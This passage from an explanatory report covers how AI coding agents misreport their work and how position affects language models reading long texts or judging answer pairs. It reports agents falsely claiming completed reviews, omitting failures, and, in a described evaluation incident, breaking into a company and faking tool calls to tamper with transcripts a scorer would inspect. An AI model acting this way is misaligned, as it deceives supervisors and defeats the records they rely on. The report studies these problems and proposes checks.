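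Smyth and colleagues offer a second explanation, that the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always finished them. Every claim of completion would then have been true, so graders would have had no false reports to reward. But training also could not have taught the agents to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. The agents would start making false claims only later, on longer and more tedious tasks.

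The two explanations suggest different remedies. If graders are rewarding false reports, they should check the record. If the training tasks are too easy, developers should include some that agents can't finish, and reward them for admitting they didn't finish. OpenAI used the second method after the problems with o3. In OverclaimBench, 94% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. The method may still have helped, but nobody knows how the same models would have behaved without it.

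Training a model to be honest may also make it worse in other ways. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi finds the model more honest than its predecessor but somewhat more vulnerable to manipulation by hostile text. He suspects that Anthropic removed some training on such attacks because that training encouraged dishonesty.

### Where the bad news appears

The same training pressure could teach an agent to put good news first, as in the migration example, but none of these studies measures where in a report an agent puts bad news. OverclaimBench counts an admission wherever it appears, even on the last line of a separate file the agent saved. The reader in CtxGap was a model that received the whole text. Yang and colleagues checked each claim against the record regardless of its position, and Anthropic's published measures don't include placement.

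None of the 23 categories in Mittal and colleagues' list covers bad news that an agent reports where users will miss it. Such reports may be rare, or users who overlook a warning may have nothing to complain about until something breaks. Even then, many would blame themselves for not reading to the end.

It is therefore unproven that coding agents deliberately place bad news where supervisors won't read it. The false claims and omissions don't prove it either, since an agent that has lost track of what it read can make them without meaning to hide anything.

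An experiment could settle this by giving an agent a reason to want approval, as in the reversed-interest test for manipulation, and recording where each known problem appears in its report. The researchers would also need to count omissions. Suppose an agent without that reason mentions a failed test in 80% of its reports, and an agent with it does so in 50%. If both put the failure in third place on average when they mention it, comparing positions alone would show no difference between them. The experiment would also need human readers with a time limit, because an unfavourable position matters only if readers miss the problem.

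### Asking the agent directly

The CtxGap agents answered almost all questions about their work correctly, so a supervisor could just ask. Asking takes little effort and requires no change to the agent, but the supervisor has to know what to ask. The researchers wrote their questions after a model had searched the full record for facts, whereas a supervisor who has never heard of the password problem has no reason to ask about other devices.

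A general question doesn't solve this. Even with the general instruction to assess the remaining risk, people who read the reports did far worse than people who had the full record.

The agent's answer may also be wrong. In OverclaimBench, the user had asked how the agent scoped its review, and most agents with incomplete reviews didn't answer honestly. CtxGap asked about events that were in the record, while OverclaimBench depended on things that hadn't happened. Supervisors should probably trust an agent's answer to "Which tests failed?" more than its answer to "Did you read everything?" Instead of asking the second question, they could ask for a list of the files the agent opened and compare it with the folder.

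Users' challenges got agents to correct themselves in the cases Yang and colleagues collected. But the researchers selected cases in which the agent admitted the problem, so the collection doesn't show how often a challenge works. An agent might also withdraw a correct claim to please an annoyed user.

### Tying claims to the record

Yang and colleagues propose that agents attach evidence to every important claim. An agent would name the version it tested, the conditions, the relevant part of the record, and what remained unchecked. In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated connection and told the user that it should start normally, but the plugin froze when the user tried it. A better report would have given the result of the simulated test and said that nobody had tried the plugin in the real program. The researchers haven't tested whether such reports lead to better decisions.

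Software can check claims too. Yang's team built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was just asked to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

A detector of this kind can't find omissions, because it starts from what the agent wrote. An agent that wrote only "I edited three files" would pass. Developers who rewarded agents for avoiding false claims could therefore get shorter reports that left out more. Yang and colleagues recognize this danger and suggest that graders also mark down reports that withdraw or play down real progress. That would discourage vague reports, but it wouldn't reveal a failure the agent never mentioned.

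A log is a reliable check only if software outside the agent's control writes it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Some of them expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with those transcripts. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, according to Smyth and colleagues.

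### Requiring certain fields

A team could require every report to have fixed fields, such as failed attempts, unresolved risks and unread files. Xu and colleagues tested something similar by adding different kinds of summary to the original reports. They looked separately at facts that a reader couldn't infer from other information.

| Addition to the reports | Typical length of the addition | Score on facts that readers couldn't infer |
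|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2% |
| Ordinary summary | 1,573 characters | 3% |
| Structured summary | 3,184 characters | 28% |
| Summary of the kinds of fact most often missing | 5,694 characters | 60% |

Much of the improvement seems to come from the extra length. When the last kind of summary had to be about as short as the ordinary one, it scored 11%. In the experiment where whole reports were rewritten at a fixed total length, asking for the kinds of fact most often missing worked no better than asking for a good report. For a supervisor with little time, the improvement may not justify reading nearly 6,000 more characters.

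Required fields take away the agent's choice of where to put bad news, as a fixed rule for ordering inspection findings does, and these scores don't capture that advantage. An agent that leaves a "Failed attempts" field empty is also claiming that no attempts failed, which somebody can check. The agent can still fill in the field falsely, and OverclaimBench suggests many would.

The software that runs the agent could fill in some of the report's fields. For example, it could count the files the agent opened and print "28 of 40 files opened" at the top, whatever the agent wrote underneath. A correct count would not guarantee a thorough review. In about 18% of the OverclaimBench runs in which agents opened every file, they covered less than half of the lines.

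## When the reviewer is a language model

Instead of reading the property company's file, the official could give it to a language model and ask for the problems. A model doesn't tire, and it processes every page, but experiments show that models also use some parts of a text more than others. Position can therefore matter even when the reader skips nothing. The neglected parts vary with the model and the task, so a model may miss different things than a person would.

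### Why a model can neglect text it has in front of it

A model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it writes, it gives every earlier token a relevance score s and turns the scores into weights:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. Suppose one token about the fire door scores 5 and all the others score 0. In a text of 100 tokens, that token gets 60% of the weight. In a text of 10,000, it gets 1.5%. The example exaggerates the problem, because real models repeat this step many times and can learn to score important tokens much higher. Still, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance* (2025) reports that longer inputs lowered performance even when all the relevant evidence came immediately before the question.

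Position matters for reasons other than length. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, attributes its effect to the design of most chat models. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the opening of a text influences everything after it, while a direct connection through the model's layers favours the final token. He found this U-shaped pattern in untrained versions of Qwen2 and GPT-2. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its main title with an older study, attributes the pattern to training on a mixture of tasks, some requiring distant information and others recent information. Both explanations could be partly right, but the design doesn't make the pattern inevitable, because some recent models hardly show it.

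### Finding a fact, in 2023 and since

The older study, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), made the problem widely known. It gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer, and the researchers varied its position. The table shows the share of correct answers with 20 passages.

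| Place of the answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% |
| No passages given | 56.1% | 48.3% |
| Only the right passage given | 88.3% | 76.1% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored slightly lower with the answer in the tenth passage than with no passages at all. Claude 1.3's score varied by only about 4 points across positions, so the size of the effect already depended on the model. The pattern remained when the researchers shuffled the other passages and told the models that the order was random, which suggests that it didn't come from a tendency to treat earlier passages as more relevant, as in search results.

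Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) ran a similar test on newer models in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They inserted invented facts at ten depths in passages of ten lengths from Balzac's novels, then asked questions about them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 found more than 98% of the stated facts, with almost no difference by depth. GPT-5 mini dropped to about 80% when the facts were halfway through. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still less accurate in the middle than at either end, and its accuracy on questions that required an inference fell to nearly 50% there.

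The effect on finding a stated fact has almost disappeared in some models but not in all. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues, described earlier, that models trained to reason at length show almost no position bias. However, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested smaller models from 2025, and no one seems to have published comparable measurements for the leading models of autumn 2026.

A model that finds one hidden passage may still do poorly when the evidence is scattered. When Ebrahimzadeh and Salili spread ten facts through a full-length text, Claude Haiku 4.5 got at most 20% of the inference questions right, even with most of the facts near the two ends, so neglect of the middle can't explain the result. Chroma's *Context Rot* reports that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma has a commercial interest in software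 that selects text for models, so it benefits if developers avoid long inputs.

### Finding a defect nobody has described

An official who asks the model for "any problems" gives it much less guidance than the specific questions in the CtxGap test did, and position effects look different in open-ended tasks like this.

Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, asked six models to find security flaws in code. In one experiment, they moved the same flawed code through files of up to 25,000 characters in steps of 500. The models mostly missed flaws near the end of the longest files, even though these fill only about 5% of GPT-4o's context window. When the models named the wrong line, it was usually near the beginning of the file. In real files, most of these flaws occur in the first 10,000 characters, so Sovrano and colleagues suggest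 that the models may have learned to use position as a clue. *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (2025) reports that models located faults best in the first quarter of a program and worst in the last.

The order of a list can matter even when the list is short. In *Order Matters!*, Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o mini a failing software test and a list of the methods, or blocks of code, that had run during it, and asked for the ten methods most likely to be faulty. Across 501 faults in Java projects, the model ranked the faulty method first 57.4% of the time when that method was listed first in the prompt and 19.4% when it was listed last. In the shortest quarter of the prompts, which averaged six methods, the rate still dropped from 79% to 44%.

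When the methods were listed in random order, the model ranked the faulty one first about 20% of the time, hardly more often than when the faulty one was listed last. The main effect therefore seems to be a large advantage for the ideal order rather than a special penalty for last place. Part of that advantage may come from the order of the other methods, because the ideal order also followed the way the program called them.

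Evidence from ordinary documents is weaker. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 973 Chinese financial documents and concluded that models detect errors best at the end and worst in the middle. But only six of the nine models they compared by position scored lowest in the middle, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest there. They also didn't test the same error in different positions, so the errors in the middle may have been harder to detect. Most of these models were small or old, and none of these studies of defects tested a leading model of 2026.

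### Choosing between two answers

Developers also use models as judges that compare two answers and pick the better one. They can check whether position affects the verdict by swapping the order of the answers. The verdict has flipped if the judge picks answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the same answer both times for 60 pairs, whichever answer comes first for 30, and whichever comes second for 10. The flip rate is

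(30 + 10) / 100 = 40%

The split between 30 and 10 shows that the judge leans towards the first position.

Some flips are noise. If a judge picks A with probability p regardless of the order, and its two verdicts are independent, it will flip 2p(1 − p) of the time. That is 18% when p is 0.9 and peaks at 50% when p is 0.5, so a flip rate below 50% doesn't prove that position matters. A developer can repeat the comparison in the same order and check whether swapping changes the verdict more than repetition does. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures this noise as the share of repeated trials that differ from the most common verdict. If ten identical trials give seven verdicts for A, two for B and one tie, the noise is 30%.

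A flip rate above 50% is hard to explain without position. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a judge from Google's Gemma family flipped on 78.8% of pairs. If a judge ignored the content and picked the first answer with probability q, its flip rate would be

q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 78.8% when q is about 0.88. Under that assumption, the Gemma judge picked the first answer 88% of the time, and a verdict based on only one order would be very weak evidence about the answers.

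| Judge | Flip rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 78.8% | *Who Judges Matters* |
| Yi | 53.4% | *Who Judges Matters* |
| Llama | 47.3% | *Who Judges Matters* |
| Qwen | 42.1% | *Who Judges Matters* |

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports flip rates of 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 1,120 pairs. Rates from different studies aren't directly comparable, because a judge flips more often when the two answers are close in quality.

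The direction of the bias varies too. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts in 908 cases when the order of the answers was swapped. It chose whichever answer came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had only 142 such cases, with a much weaker lean towards the second answer. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges under two conditions on AI answers that contained advertising. Only GPT-5.4 had an order effect indistinguishable from zero in both. Recent models can therefore still show position bias as judges, but a careful choice of judge can reduce it.

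### Judging in both orders

The usual correction is to ask the judge twice, with the answers in swapped order, and keep only consistent verdicts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording every flip as a tie. In the example with 100 pairs, this doubles the number of judgements and leaves 60 verdicts and 40 ties. It stops a judge that always follows position from favouring either answer, but doesn't make the judge any better at telling the answers apart.

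The ties can also hide other biases. *Who Judges Matters* measures whether judges favour answers from their own family of models. This preference was about three times as strong among consistent pairs as in the headline result, which included the flips. The consistent pairs may not be typical, but a low average bias after swapping doesn't prove that a judge is fair.

Developers could save money by repeating only the doubtful comparisons. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) describes a simple program that reads a judge's internal activity during one comparison and predicts whether swapping the order would change the verdict. It worked better than methods without that information for all four judges tested. People who rent a model over the internet usually can't see its internal activity, so they would still have to pay for both orders.

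Another option is to estimate the lean and subtract it. According to *DIAL* (2026), an established model of paired comparisons can include the order. In a simple version, each answer has a quality θ, and the log-odds that the first one wins are

θ(first) − θ(second) + β

where β is the advantage of coming first. If β is 1, the first of two equally good answers wins 73% of the time. A developer can estimate β from many comparisons and remove it from the final ranking. This simple version assumes the same lean for every pair, so it may correct the average while leaving individual verdicts wrong.

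*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that a judge with low average bias can still choose a different top answer when the order changes. It studies judges that score answers against a list of criteria, where the order of the criteria can also change the scores. For the judge with the lowest average bias, switching from a fixed order to a balanced set of orders changed the top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases.

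### Reading in chunks

A developer can also divide a long text into short chunks, so that no passage is far from the beginning or end of its chunk. Sovrano and colleagues split their files into chunks of 500 to 6,500 characters. The share of flaws the models found rose by more than 37% on average, compared with reading whole files.

That figure is probably optimistic because it uses the best chunk size for each model and type of flaw, chosen after seeing the results. More chunks also mean more guesses. A typical file in the largest group had about 8,700 characters, so 500-character chunks gave a model about 18 chances to name a line instead of one. False alarms also increased. For instance, the models flagged a database query as unsafe because the code that made it safe was in another chunk.

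Chunks can also separate two statements that contradict each other. In an example from the financial study, the text says railway passenger numbers grew by 10.9%, while a table gives 5.7%. When He and colleagues gave five model configurations examples and asked them to look for every type of error at once, reading in chunks raised the average share of errors found from 28% to 38%. But the share of flagged sentences that were real errors fell from 37% to 15%. Chunks did better overall when the models looked for one type of error at a time, so neither method is always better.

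Rafi and colleagues reduced the loss of context by passing the model's ranking from each chunk to the next. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini ranked the faulty method first.

| Methods in each prompt | Faulty method first in the list | Faulty method last in the list |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 57.4% | 19.4% |
| Up to 50 | 55.5% | 33.9% |
| Up to 30 | 52.1% | 34.9% |
| Up to 10 | 43.3% | 42.1% |

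Small chunks almost eliminated the gap, but they lost the benefit of a good order. This is worthwhile when nobody knows where the fault is, since the 42% result with small chunks is about twice the result for a random order read all at once. However, covering 50 methods takes five prompts instead of one.

### Several passes in different orders

Two orders are enough for a pair of answers, but ten findings have more than 3.6 million possible orders. The official could instead run ten passes, moving the first finding to the end after each pass, so that every finding occupies every place once. This takes ten times as much computation as a single pass and, like any shuffling, works only for material that makes sense in any order.

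The official must then combine the results. Suppose each pass has a 60% chance of flagging the fire door and raises two false alarms. If the official accepts anything flagged in at least one of five passes, the chance of catching the door rises to 99%, but the official may have to check up to ten false alarms. If a finding needs three flags out of five, most of the false alarms may disappear, but the chance of catching the door is only 68%.

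These figures assume that the passes fail independently. If the model can't recognize a jammed fire door as a hazard, it will miss the problem in every order, and extra passes will only make the lack of a warning look more convincing. None of the defect studies above tests whether combining several full readings in different orders finds more problems.

### The model's list still needs a reader

Whichever approach is used, a person receives the model's findings as another ordered text. When each prompt contained ten methods, GPT-4o mini ranked the faulty method first in 42% to 43% of cases and included it in its top ten in 68% to 72%. In at least 24% of cases, therefore, a programmer who checked only the first suggestion would miss a fault that the model had listed. Rafi and colleagues cite research showing that developers usually examine only a few of the top suggestions.

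The official is in a similar position if the model lists the door ninth, or plays it down as AI summaries sometimes do. Unlike a 400-page file, a one-page list is short enough to read to the end in fifteen minutes, but it contains only what the model flagged. To find out what the model tends to miss, someone has to read a random sample of the pages in which it found nothing wrong.
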